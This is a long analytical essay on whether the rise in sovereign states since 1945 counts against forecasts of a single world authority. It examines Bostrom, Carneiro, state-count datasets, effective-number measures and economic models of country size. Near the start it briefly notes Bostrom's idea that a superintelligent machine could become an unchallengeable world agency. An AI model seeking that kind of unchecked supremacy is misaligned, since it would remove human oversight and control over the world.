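# The Growth in the Number of Sovereign States since 1945 as Evidence against a Trend toward a Singleton

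## The forecast of a single world authority and the objection to it

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that Earth-originating intelligent life will probably form one eventually. Part of his argument is historical. Human beings once lived in small independent bands, then in chiefdoms and city-states, and now live in nation states that belong to alliances and international organisations. A single world authority seems to be the next step. Anthropologists and political scientists have also forecast that the number of independent political units, which has fallen over thousands of years, will keep falling until one is left. But the number of sovereign states has risen from between 50 and 75 in 1945, depending on the list, to about 195 today.

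### What a singleton is

In Bostrom's definition, the top-level agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The agency could take different forms, such as a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans.

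In one of Bostrom's examples, a singleton forms without a ruler, through a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people accept the code and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, outsiders may gain by joining, and the code could spread to everyone. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is also detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society.

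World government is only one kind of singleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* entry describes world government as all humankind united under one common political authority, but some arrangements that fit this description would not be singletons. Bostrom's example is a government of the whole Earth with independent space colonies within reach. A loose federation whose members could secede at will would not be a singleton either, because it could not protect its own supremacy. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as halting an arms race.

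The definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a world with a huge variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as in a liberal democracy. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, while the inhabitants hardly notice it from day to day. Such a world could still have 195 national governments. A historical argument from the number of states to a conclusion about a singleton therefore needs a further premise linking the two.

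### Bostrom's argument from history

The argument takes up two sentences of the note. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Over the course of history, higher levels of social organisation have emerged: hunter-gatherer bands, then chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now multinational organisations, regional alliances and various structures of international governance.
2. This trend will continue.
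3. The level above today's international bodies is one with effective authority over the whole world.
4. So a singleton will form.

Bostrom states the first step, citing Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*, and says that extrapolation of the trend "points to the creation of a singleton", but he leaves the reader to supply the second and third steps. He gives no rate, date or mechanism, and he relies on the argument only lightly. He calls the truth of the singleton hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it "more likely true than not". His other grounds are that better surveillance, communication and artificial intelligence might make a singleton easier to create, that one agency might gain a decisive technological lead, that support could grow as global coordination problems become more pressing, and that a catastrophe such as a war with weapons of mass destruction could speed up the process.

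The first step is about levels, and a new level can form above the old ones without reducing the number of units below. France and Germany, for example, are still states after decades in the European Union. Taken literally, then, Bostrom's premise is compatible with growth in the number of states, provided the bodies above them also multiply or strengthen. That growth bears much more directly on the anthropologists' version, because it is about the number of units.

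### Carneiro's half a million villages

Robert Carneiro, an anthropologist at the American Museum of Natural History, set out this version in a 2005 lecture in memory of Alfred Korzybski. *From Autonomous Villages to the State* traces the theory behind the numbers to his 1953 fieldwork among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who lived in one self-governing village of about 145 people. Their manioc farming yielded more, per unit of land and of labour, than the farming of the Inca, whose empire held some ten million people. Carneiro concluded that a food surplus was not enough to produce a state, and that war was not enough either, since Amazonian villages also fought one another.

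Carneiro attributed the difference to the land. In Amazonia cultivable forest stretched in every direction, so a defeated village could move away and plant again. On the coast of Peru, short rivers run from the Andes to the Pacific through desert. Once the valleys had filled up, a defeated village had nowhere to go, and the victor subjugated it. This produced the first political units larger than a village, which anthropologists call chiefdoms. Stronger chiefdoms then conquered weaker ones until some valleys each had a single kingdom. Carneiro calls this confinement circumscription, and he also finds it along the Nile, in the Valley of Mexico and on islands such as Crete. Neighbours can also hem a village in, though the process takes longer.

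Enlargement was reversible at every stage. Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, left conquered chiefs in office because that was convenient, and by 1560 one of them had stopped paying tribute and broken away. Coosa had to enlist passing Spaniards to help bring the rebels back under its control. Half a century later, Powhatan, who ruled a chiefdom of 163 villages in Virginia, instead replaced the local chiefs with his own relatives.

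At the end of the lecture, Carneiro estimates that the number of autonomous political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, most of them villages. Villages kept growing and splitting after that, but larger units absorbed them faster than new ones formed, and by 2005 the total had fallen to 193. He says in the lecture that the process has run "almost irresistibly" and that its ultimate end is clearly the political unification of the world. In an interview printed with it, he calls the trend toward a world state irresistible. But he says that a world state, if it comes, "would take hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

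Some of this is less certain than it sounds. The half million is a rough estimate, and the political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, cites an earlier one by Carneiro that put the peak at 600,000 around 1000 BC. The mechanism is also disputed. In *The Circumscription Theory*, Carneiro later restated it as a coercive theory, in contrast to voluntaristic theories in which villages give up their independence in their own interest. *Population Pressure Problems*, a reply, objects that the evidence does not support population pressure as the cause of war and states, because population seems to have fallen just before states arose in lower Mesopotamia and in the Valley of Oaxaca, one of Carneiro's confirming cases. *Emergence of Chiefdoms and States*, the editors' summary of the debate, finds the critics convincing on some points and Carneiro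 on others.

A forecast that the number of states will keep falling could be right even if it rests on a mistaken account of how the first states arose. It is more vulnerable to a change in what makes polities merge now. In the interview, Carneiro said, "Societies never voluntarily give up their sovereignty." If he is right, the number of states can fall substantially only while some states can still conquer and absorb others.

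### Projected dates

In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) analysed all 289 cases in the Outline of Archaeological Traditions, a catalogue for comparing prehistoric societies. They found that political integration had increased along a quadratic curve over the past 12,000 years, and concluded from the curve that a world state will likely appear by AD 5000. They acknowledged potential methodological and theoretical problems with the analysis, but thought the extrapolation reasonable.

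Taagepera used data on the territories and populations of large polities over 5,000 years. He calculated an effective number of polities, which gives large polities more weight than small ones, and fitted an exponential curve, which assumes that the number falls by a constant percentage each year. The curve fits the area-based numbers well, accounting for 90 percent of the variation, and the population-based numbers less well, accounting for 68 percent. He also collected earlier projections by Naroll (1967), Marano (1973) and Carneiro (1978). Taagepera and Nemčok returned to the question in *More People, Fewer States* (2024).

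| Projection | What it extrapolates | Date of a single polity |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll | Record of historical empires | 50 percent chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro (1978) | Number of political units | About 2300 |
| Marano | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera | Effective number, by area | About 3800 |
| Taagepera | Effective number, by population | About 4300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration in 289 archaeological cases | By 5000 |
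| Taagepera and Nemčok | Several measures combined | By 4600 |

The dates differ by almost three thousand years, so the answer depends heavily on the quantity chosen and the shape of the curve. The dates behind the last row also vary. In the chapter *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, the effective number of states reaches one around 3700 by area and around 5000 by population, while in *How Top States Have Become Larger*, the largest state fills the world around 4400 by area and around 5300 by population. Taagepera and Nemčok think a single world state is highly unlikely much before 3000.

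In one of the early forecasts, Naroll assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. He saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to shrink or break up, but it broke up 24 years later. Taagepera warned that extrapolation is not prediction, and he had a further worry about his own curve. Empires often set new records for size by claiming thinly peopled steppe, desert and tundra, and none is left to claim except in Antarctica. A state could now set a new record only by gaining territory from other states, through conquest or merger.

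### The objection

Carneiro said in 2005 that the number of political units was "down to" 193. Measured from 1500 BC, it was. Measured from 1945 it was up, to somewhere between two and a half and four times the earlier figure. A comparison of two endpoints 3,500 years apart cannot show this, and the objection to the forecast starts from what the comparison leaves out. It comes in two strengths. The weak form says that consolidation, the merging or conquest of polities into fewer and larger ones, is not steady:

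1. Extrapolating a trend supports a forecast only as far as the trend has been steady.
2. Since 1945 the number of sovereign states has risen from between 50 and 75 to about 195.
3. This is a movement against the supposed trend, and it has lasted some eighty years.
4. So the trend is unsteady, and it supports the forecast of a singleton less well than a smooth decline would.

The strong form says that there is no trend to extrapolate:

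1. A past trend is a guide to the future only if whatever drove it is still at work.
2. Since 1945 the number of sovereign states has risen from between 50 and 75 to about 195.
3. It rose because the main force that used to merge polities, conquest, has stopped doing so, and nothing of comparable strength has replaced it.
4. So the long decline is a finished episode, and it gives the forecast no support.

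Most of the forecasters could accept the weak form. Taagepera and Nemčok acknowledge that the number of states has increased over the past hundred years, call the immediate future "wide open" and expect more reversals, since a century has often been enough to transform the number and size of states. But the weak form does cast doubt on the forecast dates. If the number of units fell at a constant rate from half a million in 1500 BC to 193 in 2005, the rate would be about 0.22 percent a year, and the count would reach one around AD 4350. The same calculation made in 1945, with 50 to 75 states, gives a date between about 3400 and 3630. Sixty years of new states therefore delayed the projected end point by at least seven centuries, although the long-run trend is still downward.

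The strong form depends on its third premise, which Carneiro's theory supports more than he seems to have noticed. If societies never give up sovereignty voluntarily, and conquest no longer merges them, consolidation ought to stop. In *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2010) support the premise with a longer history. They argue that the European state system has been exceptionally resistant to takeover by a single empire, partly because its leading powers, first the Dutch, then the British, then the United States, drew their wealth from commerce and overseas colonies rather than from tribute exacted from conquered neighbours. Coalitions also defeated those who attempted a takeover, including Napoleonic France and twentieth-century Germany. They nevertheless hold that the long-term trend is toward a global state, citing the growth of leading powers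 relative to the whole system and the rise of international organisations.

Another way to resist the premise is to argue that the count of states misleads, though whether it does depends on what one wants to measure. By Taagepera's area-based measure, decolonization since the 1940s has put only a "small upward kink" in the curve.

The other is to say that consolidation has changed its form. In *Plunging to Leviathan?*, the anthropologist Robert Bates Graber (2006) made a case for world unification without global war. Carneiro, in a comment for the publisher, was sceptical but hoped Graber was right. Graber's *Is Political Evolution Over?* (2015) tries to explain why the average population of nations grew only modestly in the twentieth century, despite plenty of war and apparently rising population pressure. Graber suggests that perhaps war and crowding are necessary but not sufficient for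 political growth, and growth will resume by force of arms. Or perhaps growth continued as voluntary federation, with states giving up a little autonomy to join the League of Nations and then the United Nations. He supports the second explanation by reporting a strong statistical relationship between federation and population density.

That evidence is weak. The regression has eleven data points, one per decade, and two quantities that each trend in one direction over a century will usually correlate whether or not one causes the other. Joining the United Nations is also very different from the conquest of a village in Peru. Chase-Dunn and Inoue observe that states can go to war and stay in the United Nations, whereas the provinces of a federal state may not make war on one another.

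Recent decades can support the opposite forecast. Coughlan (2015), in the magazine *Village*, noted that the number of states had grown nearly fourfold in seventy years and expected 300 or 400 states or more over the coming century, as peoples with their own languages seek to govern themselves. Papanikos (2026) writes of a "persistent upward trend in the number of states", which political and historical accounts of single episodes often leave unexplained. The direction of the trend depends on the starting year, since the number of political units has fallen by more than 99.9 percent from Carneiro's estimate for 1500 BC but has grown to at least two and a half times its 1945 level.

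## How to count states and measure consolidation

### From 51 or 74 to 195

The usual count of 195 states today consists of the 193 members of the United Nations and its two observer states, the Holy See and Palestine. It excludes Taiwan and Kosovo, which govern themselves. The number for 1945 is harder to settle. The United Nations had 51 founding members, but these were the winners of the Second World War and countries friendly to them. They included India, which became independent two years later, and Ukraine and Byelorussia, which were part of the Soviet Union, but not Italy, Japan, Sweden or Switzerland. *The Size of Nations* (2003), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore, counts 74 independent countries in 1945. This is the better baseline because it does not depend on UN membership. The number of states today is 2.6 times that baseline and 3.8 times the UN's founding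 membership.

UN membership is still a fair guide to when new states appeared, if one subtracts existing states that joined late. Membership rose to 76 by 1955, but ten of the sixteen countries that joined that year were European states, such as Italy and Spain, that had existed all along. The largest wave followed, with sixteen African countries joining in 1960 alone. Membership reached 117 in 1965 and 154 in 1980, by which time most colonies in Asia, Africa and the Caribbean had become independent. Growth then nearly stopped for a decade, and in 1990 the two Yemens merged, as did the two Germanies. Membership jumped from 159 at the end of 1990 to 185 at the end of 1994. Twelve of the new members had been part of the Soviet Union and four had been part of Yugoslavia.

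Only eight countries have joined the UN after 1994, and five of them (Kiribati, Nauru, Tonga, Tuvalu and Switzerland) had been independent for decades. The other three were new states: East Timor in 2002, Montenegro in 2006 and South Sudan in 2011. Kosovo, which declared independence in 2008, is a fourth new state, though many governments do not recognise it. PolGeoNow's *How Many Countries Are There in the World in 2026?* (2011), as updated in January 2026, still gives 195 countries by the UN's reckoning. Its one change from the previous year is that Somaliland, long independent in practice, now has at least partial recognition. At one or two new states a decade, the world would not reach the 300 or 400 that Coughlan expects within a century without another wave of new states.

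Decolonization changed the legal status of territories much more than their borders. *Mapping the International System, 1886-2019* (Schvitz, Girardin and colleagues, 2022) traces the borders of colonies as well as states. In 1946, Africa had 54 states and dependencies, four of them independent. Today it has 54 UN members.

### Which polities to include

The number of states counted before 1945 depends heavily on how a state is defined. Political scientists built the best-known list, the Correlates of War Project's, to identify which wars since 1816 were between states. For the years before 1920, the project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) requires a population of more than 500,000 and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. From 1920 a state qualifies by belonging to the League of Nations or the United Nations, or by having 500,000 people and missions from any two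 major powers.

The project's founders chose Britain and France because other governments generally followed their lead on recognition. The founders also used their judgement to make exceptions. They left out India between the wars, though it was a member of the League of Nations, because it did not control its own foreign policy. They also left out Manchukuo, Japan's puppet state in Manchuria, but included Outer Mongolia, although the Soviet Union was the only major power that recognised it. The list now has 195 states, which happens to equal the number of UN members and observers combined, but it includes Taiwan and Kosovo and leaves out the Holy See and Palestine.

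For 1820, the same rules give 23 states, all in Europe and the Americas. The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths object that this leaves out vast regions of the globe. Tanisha Fazal's *State Membership in the International System* partly addresses this by accepting a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France as recognition, which adds a number of polities to the list.

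Butcher and Griffiths (2020) went further and wrote new rules in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*. A state must have at least 10,000 people, autonomy over a specific population, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors. Our World in Data's *Sovereign state* (2023) describes the last two tests more plainly as internal control over much of the territory, recognition by other states and control of foreign relations. These rules give 482 states between 1816 and 2016. Strictly, these are spells of independence, because a state that lost and regained independence can appear more than once, as the Balinese kingdom of Gianyar does, with three entries.

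| List | Minimum population | States around 1820 | Lowest point | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | 500,000 (before 1920) | 23 | The start of the list | 195 |
| ISD, version 1 | 100,000 | 134 (in 1816) | 1912 | About 180 |
| ISD, version 2 | 10,000 | About 219 | Around the First World War | About 195 |

During the nineteenth century, the number of states climbs from a low start on the Correlates of War list but falls steeply on the International System(s) Dataset (ISD). *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* (Griffiths and Butcher 2013) describes the first version of the ISD, in which the fall comes in the middle of the century through accession, conquest and unification, and the number reaches a low in 1912 and grows after 1945. The estimate of 219 states for 1820 comes from Griffiths and Butcher's later book. According to a review of that book,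 *Before Colonization* in the Asian Review of Books, the two lists converge around the First World War, when colonial rule was near its greatest extent.

The collapse is clear in the version 2 case list, which has 120 entries that version 1 lacked. All but two of them had ended by the close of 1911. Fifty-six ended between 1881 and 1911, nearly all in Africa and Southeast Asia, among them the Benin Empire in 1897 and the Balinese kingdoms of Badung and Tabanan in 1906. Colonial powers did not cause all the losses. Twelve small German states ended in 1866 alone, as Prussia brought northern Germany under its leadership.

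The second list is better for measuring consolidation. Britain's conquest of Benin was a clear case of consolidation, but the Correlates of War list doesn't count it because Benin was never on that list.

Griffiths (2025) writes in *Colonization* that there were more states in 1825 than there are today, and that European colonialism destroyed most of them. This is right with a population threshold of 10,000. It is wrong with the earlier threshold of 100,000, because there were 134 states that large in 1816 and about 180 of today's UN members are. A threshold lower still than 10,000 would raise the early figure further, and one the size of a single village would give Carneiro's half a million.

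Sovereignty was also harder to define. Most of the states that Griffiths and Butcher added ruled through vassals who kept a good deal of autonomy. Borders were vague and rulers' authority could overlap, so whether a vassal was a small state or part of a large one is partly a matter of judgement. Recognition also meant less. *The State Made the System and the System Made the State* (Griffiths and McCall, 2026) argues that where states had little contact with one another, they had less need of acceptance into a club of states. A test based on recognition therefore suits 1950 better than 1820. Scholars are still working on the definition. *Conceptualizing and Operationalizing the “Interstate System”* (Diehl, Goertz and colleagues, 2025) is a joint paper on it by a group that includes the makers of several rival lists, among them Fazal, Butcher, Griffiths and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch.

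How the rise since 1945 looks depends largely on the year the count starts. In these totals, the number of states has multiplied several times over since 1912, but it fell steeply between 1820 and 1912 and today is still slightly below its 1820 level, so one could fairly describe decolonization as a recovery. Even 1820 is an arbitrary starting point. The number of states in South Asia had risen sharply during the eighteenth century as the Mughal Empire retreated, so a list that begins in 1816 starts near a peak for the region and makes the later decline look more like a long-run tendency than it was. The record from 1820 does establish that the number of states can fall by a large fraction within a century and can rise again just as fast.

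### The share of the largest polity

A singleton has authority over everyone, so the number of small states matters less to the forecast than the largest polity's share of the world's population. Bostrom also prefers this measure. In note 34 to chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he observes that going from a band of 100 people to a state of a billion is a rise of seven orders of magnitude. The rise in share may be only two orders of magnitude, because the world's population grew as well.

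Much of that rise also happened very early. Taagepera estimates that the world had perhaps 14 million people around 3200 BC, and that Upper and Lower Egypt, the first known states larger than a chiefdom, together had about one million. Once united, Egypt would have held about 7 percent of humanity. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that the largest polity's share of the world's population has only doubled or tripled in five thousand years.

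Better figures exist for the last two centuries. The first three rows below use the economist Angus Maddison's historical population estimates, and the last row uses United Nations estimates.

| Year | Most populous polity | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | China | 37 percent |
| 1913 | China | 24 percent |
| 1950 | China | 22 percent |
| 2025 | India | 18 percent |

The most populous state's share of world population has halved since 1820. In 1913 the British Empire had about 412 million people, or 23 percent of the world's population. This was close to China's share, so counting the empire instead would hardly change the result. The share did not rise during the nineteenth century either, although a few governments gained control over hundreds of millions of people. According to Taagepera and Nemčok, the share of the most populous empire has historically grown in proportion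 to the square root of world population, a regularity they cannot explain. By that rule, the roughly eightfold increase in world population since 1820 should have nearly tripled the share.

This counts against the forecast, but less than it seems to. China's share fell mainly because other populations grew faster, and emigration contributed little. Differences in population growth can change the measure a lot even when no borders change. The figures show that no state has been getting closer to containing most of humanity, but they are only weak evidence that large states are breaking up.

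### The effective number of polities

The largest-polity share ignores everything below the top. Taagepera's effective number of polities takes in the whole distribution. The calculation is to square each polity's share of the total, add up the squares, and divide one by the sum:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Suppose three polities hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the world's people. The squares of these shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the effective number of polities is 1/0.38, or 2.63. If ten microstates, each with 0.1 percent of the world's people, break away from the largest polity, the count of states rises from 3 to 13. The largest share falls to 0.49 and the sum of squares to about 0.370, so the effective number rises only to 2.70. If the largest polity instead splits into equal halves, the count rises only from 3 to 4, but the effective number rises to 3.92.

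Taagepera estimated that the effective number by area may have been as high as a million before the first states formed. It stayed above 8,000 until about 650 BC, then swung between roughly 1,000 when empires broke down and 30 at the height of the Mongol Empire. It reached its lowest value, 9, in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest. By 1990 it had risen to 19, and the break-up of the Soviet Union alone raised it to 24.

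So the area-based figure grew by a factor of 2.7 in seventy years, about as much as the count of states has grown from Alesina and Spolaore's 74. Taagepera's "small upward kink" looks small because his graph has a logarithmic scale that runs up to a million. However, the 1925 low depends heavily on his decision to treat Canada and Australia as British until they joined the United Nations in 1945, although both already ran most of their own affairs. Counting them separately in 1925 would raise the effective number from 9 to about 15 and make the later growth considerably smaller.

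The population-based series is stronger evidence against the forecast. It fell from about a thousand to about 5 by AD 100, and Taagepera describes it as essentially stationary since then. It was about 5 again after 1800 and 15 in 1995. The exponential curve that he extends to a single polity around AD 4300 therefore slopes downward because of the decline before AD 100, and by this measure there was no lasting consolidation in the next nineteen centuries. Taagepera attributes the pattern largely to China, which was so populous that, whenever it was united, it almost determined the effective number by itself.

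The same series shows that some new states changed the effective number much more than others. In 1913 it was below 9 because China and the British Empire were so populous. By 1975 it was 14. The independence of India and Pakistan accounts for much of the increase, since British India had held roughly three quarters of the empire's people. The United Nations has gained 49 members since 1975, but this has scarcely changed how the world's people are divided among governments. The effective number, calculated from current UN population figures, is still about 14.

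Taagepera also doubted that states would fragment much further. Even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Canada lost Quebec, China lost Tibet, and India lost Kashmir and the Sikh region, the area-based number would still be below 30. For the world to return to the fragmentation of 1500, the United States, Brazil, Australia and the ethnically Han parts of China would all have to break up.

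Area and population are also poor proxies for power. In 1975, the effective number was 21 by area, 14 by population, and 10 by gross national product. Canada has the second-largest territory in the world but is far from the second most powerful state. A forecast about an agency that no one can challenge should use a measure of military or economic strength, but for most of history those figures do not exist.

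### Authority above states

All these measures treat the sovereign state as the top level, so they miss the new levels above it on which Bostrom's argument rests.

The European Union is the most developed case. Its law overrides the national law of 27 member states in the fields they have handed to it, it conducts their trade policy, and most of them share a currency. Counting it as one polity would cut the 193 UN members to 167. The effective number by population would fall only from about 14.2 to 13.6, because the Union has 5 or 6 percent of the world's people. Neither change is a good measure of how much authority has moved to the Union. Members also keep the right to leave, as Britain did in 2020, and no singleton could allow that.

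The United Nations Security Council has authority over more states but less power to enforce its decisions. Its fifteen members can impose sanctions and authorise war, and the UN Charter requires every member state to carry out the Council's decisions. But the Council has no army, and any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. It can therefore coerce a weak state when the strongest states agree, but it can't coerce those states themselves.

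In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals and will fight when others refuse. As weapons grow more destructive, this fighting becomes harder to bear. He expects states first to accept one another's right to exist, then to give up war as a way of settling disputes, and then to promise to defend one another against aggressors. Wendt thinks each of these arrangements is unstable because nothing stops a state from abandoning it. In his view, only a common authority with a monopoly on legitimate violence can guarantee recognition to everyone, and he guessed that it would arrive within 100 to 200 years.

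Under Wendt's world state, existing states could keep local autonomy and even national armies, provided that a common structure could command those armies against a threat. Growth in the number of states therefore does not count against Wendt's view in the way it counts against Carneiro's. If anything, it supports Wendt's view, since most of the new states came from peoples who demanded recognition as equals.

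The weakest part of Wendt's argument is the claim that a world state is inevitable. If every arrangement short of a world state is unstable, the system will keep changing, but it can move away from a world state as easily as toward one. Nuclear deterrence may also make a world of separate states stable enough to last, since fear of the next war can restrain governments that have no common authority above them. The states best placed to create such an authority already have the recognition that Wendt thinks everyone is struggling for, so they have little reason to submit to one.

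## Why the number of states rose

Economists can explain the rise in the number of states without assuming that history moves in any direction. A large country costs less per person to run than a small one, but its government has to serve people who want different things. States tend to be smaller and more numerous when these differences matter more than the savings. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore 1997) models this trade-off and gives a rough idea of how much would have to change before a single world government became the best arrangement.

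### The Alesina–Spolaore model

In the model, the world's people live evenly spaced along a line of length 1, and nobody can move. Each country is a stretch of the line with a government in the middle. Position on the line stands for political preference as well as geography, so people who live farther from their government also disagree with it more. The result depends on two quantities, k and ga. A government costs k regardless of the country's size, and the residents share that cost equally. Each person loses ga for each unit of distance from the government, where g is the value of the government's services to someone living next to it and a is the rate at which distance reduces that value.

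Suppose there are N countries of equal size. Their governments cost kN in total. People live at most 1/(2N) from their government, and 1/(4N) on average, so with the world's population set at 1 the total cost is:

C = kN + ga/(4N)

More countries mean more spending on governments but less distance. The total is lowest where one more government would cost as much as it saved, which is where k = ga/(4N²). The efficient number of countries is therefore:

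N = √(ga/4k)

If k = 1 and ga = 400, the efficient number of states is 10. The governments cost 10, and the losses from distance also add up to 10. *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004) derives a formula that includes trade, and it reduces to this one when goods cross borders at no cost.

Voters would choose more countries than that. Moving from N countries to N + 1 raises everyone's tax by k. It shortens the average person's distance by 1/(4N(N + 1)), but it shortens the median voter's distance by twice as much. A minority near the old capitals loses heavily, which pulls down the average gain and leaves the median alone. A majority will therefore support new countries until the number is the integer closest to:

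N = √(ga/2k)

Alesina and Spolaore prove this in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (2000), as part of a model that also covers war. The same expression gives the largest number of equal-sized countries that is stable when people at a border can choose which side to join. In the example, that number is √200, or about 14. The total cost is 21.1 with fourteen countries and 20 with ten, so the excess fragmentation raises the total by about 6 percent.

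In *The Economics of Political Borders*, Spolaore (2012) uses three equal regions, North, Centre and South, to explain how secession can be wasteful. Each region can pay f per person for its own government or f/3 per person in a union that follows the Centre's preferences. Union saves everyone 2f/3, but people in the North and South each bear a heterogeneity cost h from policies that don't match their preferences. They will vote to leave if h is above 2f/3. For the three regions together, leaving is worthwhile only if h is above f, because the Centre loses its saving too. Between those values, two thirds of the voters break up a union worth keeping. The Centre could promise to pay the others to stay, but they have reason to doubt it, since changing taxes is much easier than restoring a border. Italy made its promise to German-speaking South Tyrol more credible in 1971 by signing a treaty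 with Austria that sent disputes to the International Court of Justice.

In this model, a single world government would require a large change in ga or k. One country costs k + ga/4 and two cost 2k + ga/8, so one costs less than two only when ga is below 8k. With k = 1, ga would have to fall from 400 to below 8, a fiftyfold drop. Keeping a majority from splitting the country would take a hundredfold drop, to 4k. A proportionally equal rise in k, the cost of a government, would have the same effect, because only the ratio of ga to k matters.

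Rulers who can ignore most of their subjects will form fewer and larger states. Suppose a ruler keeps whatever taxes exceed the cost of government, but must keep a fraction δ of the population content enough not to rebel. The tax he can charge depends on the most distant person whose consent he needs. If δ is small, that person can live close to the capital, and adding distant provinces hardly lowers the tax. With free trade, rulers do best by dividing the world into √(δga/2k) countries. In the example, they form the efficient 10 countries if they need the consent of half their people, four or five if they need a tenth, and two if they need a fiftieth. Democratization raises δ and so makes large empires less profitable, even where nobody votes on borders.

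Because of the square root, large changes in the underlying quantities produce modest changes in the number of states. For the number to grow 2.6-fold, as it has since 1945 on Alesina and Spolaore's count, ga/k or δ would have to rise almost sevenfold. A rise in δ from a tenth to two thirds would be enough, and that is not an absurd description of what happened to colonial subjects. But it is a large change to attribute to one quantity, and the later versions of the model add two more quantities.

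### Adding trade and defence

Trade matters because a country's borders limit its market. In the 2004 model, income per person is Y × (ω + (1 − ω)s), where s is the country's share of world population, Y is income in a world without trade barriers, and ω measures openness from 0 (no foreign trade) to 1 (no barriers). A small country in a closed world is poor, while in a fully open world its size makes no difference to income. The efficient number of countries becomes:

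N = √((ga − 4(1 − ω)Y)/4k)

With k still at 1, ga still at 400 and Y at 75, the efficient number of countries is 5 without foreign trade, about 8 at half openness, and 10 with no trade barriers. Closing the world's borders to trade can even have the same effect as the fiftyfold fall in ga. Without foreign trade, a single country is best if Y is above 98, because it is the only way to have a world market.

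Defence works in a similar way. In the model of conflict, people meet at random and divide something of value. Compatriots split it equally, but foreigners fight over it with probability p, and their shares then depend on how much each country spends on its army. Countries of equal size spend the same amount, so nobody gains from the spending. A larger country spends less per person, and its citizens meet fewer foreigners. If e is the value at stake for each person, the number of countries that voters choose is √((ga − pe)/2k). In the example, a fall in pe from 200 to zero raises the number of countries from 10 to 14. A safer world may still have more wars in total, since it has more states that can fight one another.

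In *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2000) tested and report support for two implications of the trade argument, that the economic benefits of size depend on openness and that the trade regime has influenced when nation states form and regions secede. Spolaore summarises later regressions across countries that fit the first implication: size helps income and growth more in less open countries, and openness helps small countries much more than large ones. Singapore, with 3 million people, had the fastest growth in income per person of any country between 1960 and 1990.

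This is decent evidence that small states can prosper if they trade, but much weaker evidence that people redraw borders for that reason, as the explanation requires. Even the link between trade and growth is disputed. Alesina and colleagues acknowledge in the 2004 chapter that Rodríguez and Rodrik re-examined six well-known studies and argued that small changes in method altered the results, or that the measures of trade policy reflected other bad policies.

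The trade model also conflicts with Bostrom's argument from history, in which he lists globalization among the higher levels of social organisation that point to a singleton. In the trade model, globalization increases the number of states. *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016) offers a way to reconcile the two. It starts from a fact the trade model cannot explain. Between 1820 and the First World War, trade grew from about 2 percent of world output to 8 percent, but the number of states, by the paper's count, fell from 125 to 54.

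One explanation is that borders hinder trade because each country regulates its markets differently. While trade is modest, the most efficient way to remove a border is to combine the two countries by merger or conquest. As countries grow, more of their people dislike the public services they have to share. Eventually it becomes worth having two layers of government, with an international union to regulate markets and smaller countries to provide services. In data since 1870, growth in trade is associated with countries gaining territory before international unions existed and losing it afterwards.

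On this account, the new levels of organisation in Bostrom's argument helped cause the rise in the number of states. But the upper level that Gancia and colleagues describe only regulates markets, and nothing in their model would lead it to gain the control over security that a singleton requires.

### The timing of trade and independence

If trade openness drove the rise, the number of states should have grown fastest when openness was growing fastest. Papanikos (2026), in *The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation*, gives the number of states and the degree of openness by decade, and measures openness as exports plus imports divided by world GDP.

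| Year | Openness (percent) | Sovereign states |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 19.7 | 53 |
| 1950 | 19.9 | 77 |
| 1960 | 22.4 | 103 |
| 1970 | 25.7 | 132 |
| 1980 | 40.0 | 157 |
| 1990 | 38.1 | 166 |
| 2000 | 47.0 | 191 |
| 2010 | 56.3 | 194 |
| 2020 | 51.7 | 195 |

The model fits the data poorly. Trade openness was almost the same in 1950 as in 1910, though there were 24 more states. The world gained 55 states between 1950 and 1970, when openness rose by only 6 points, but just three between 2000 and 2010, when it rose by 9 points. A defender of the model could reply that independence movements care about the trade they expect, and that the rules for trade improved before its volume did. That may be true, but it makes the explanation hard to test.

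Defence explains the main wave no better. Most colonies became independent during the Cold War, when the risk of a major war was high, so the model predicts larger states. Alliances may explain the discrepancy by giving small states cheap protection, but Alesina and Spolaore leave alliances out of their model. The model fits the early 1990s much better. The Cold War ended, trade grew and communist rulers lost power all within a few years, which makes it difficult to tell which of the three mattered.

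The model explains why a very large empire might be hard to hold together, but it also leaves unexplained why Africa divided into the particular states it did. If people formed smaller countries to live under governments closer to their preferences, the new borders should separate groups that disagree. African borders often cut across ethnic groups instead, as the 2004 chapter itself points out, because colonial governments drew them.

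### Weak empires, self-determination and the end of conquest

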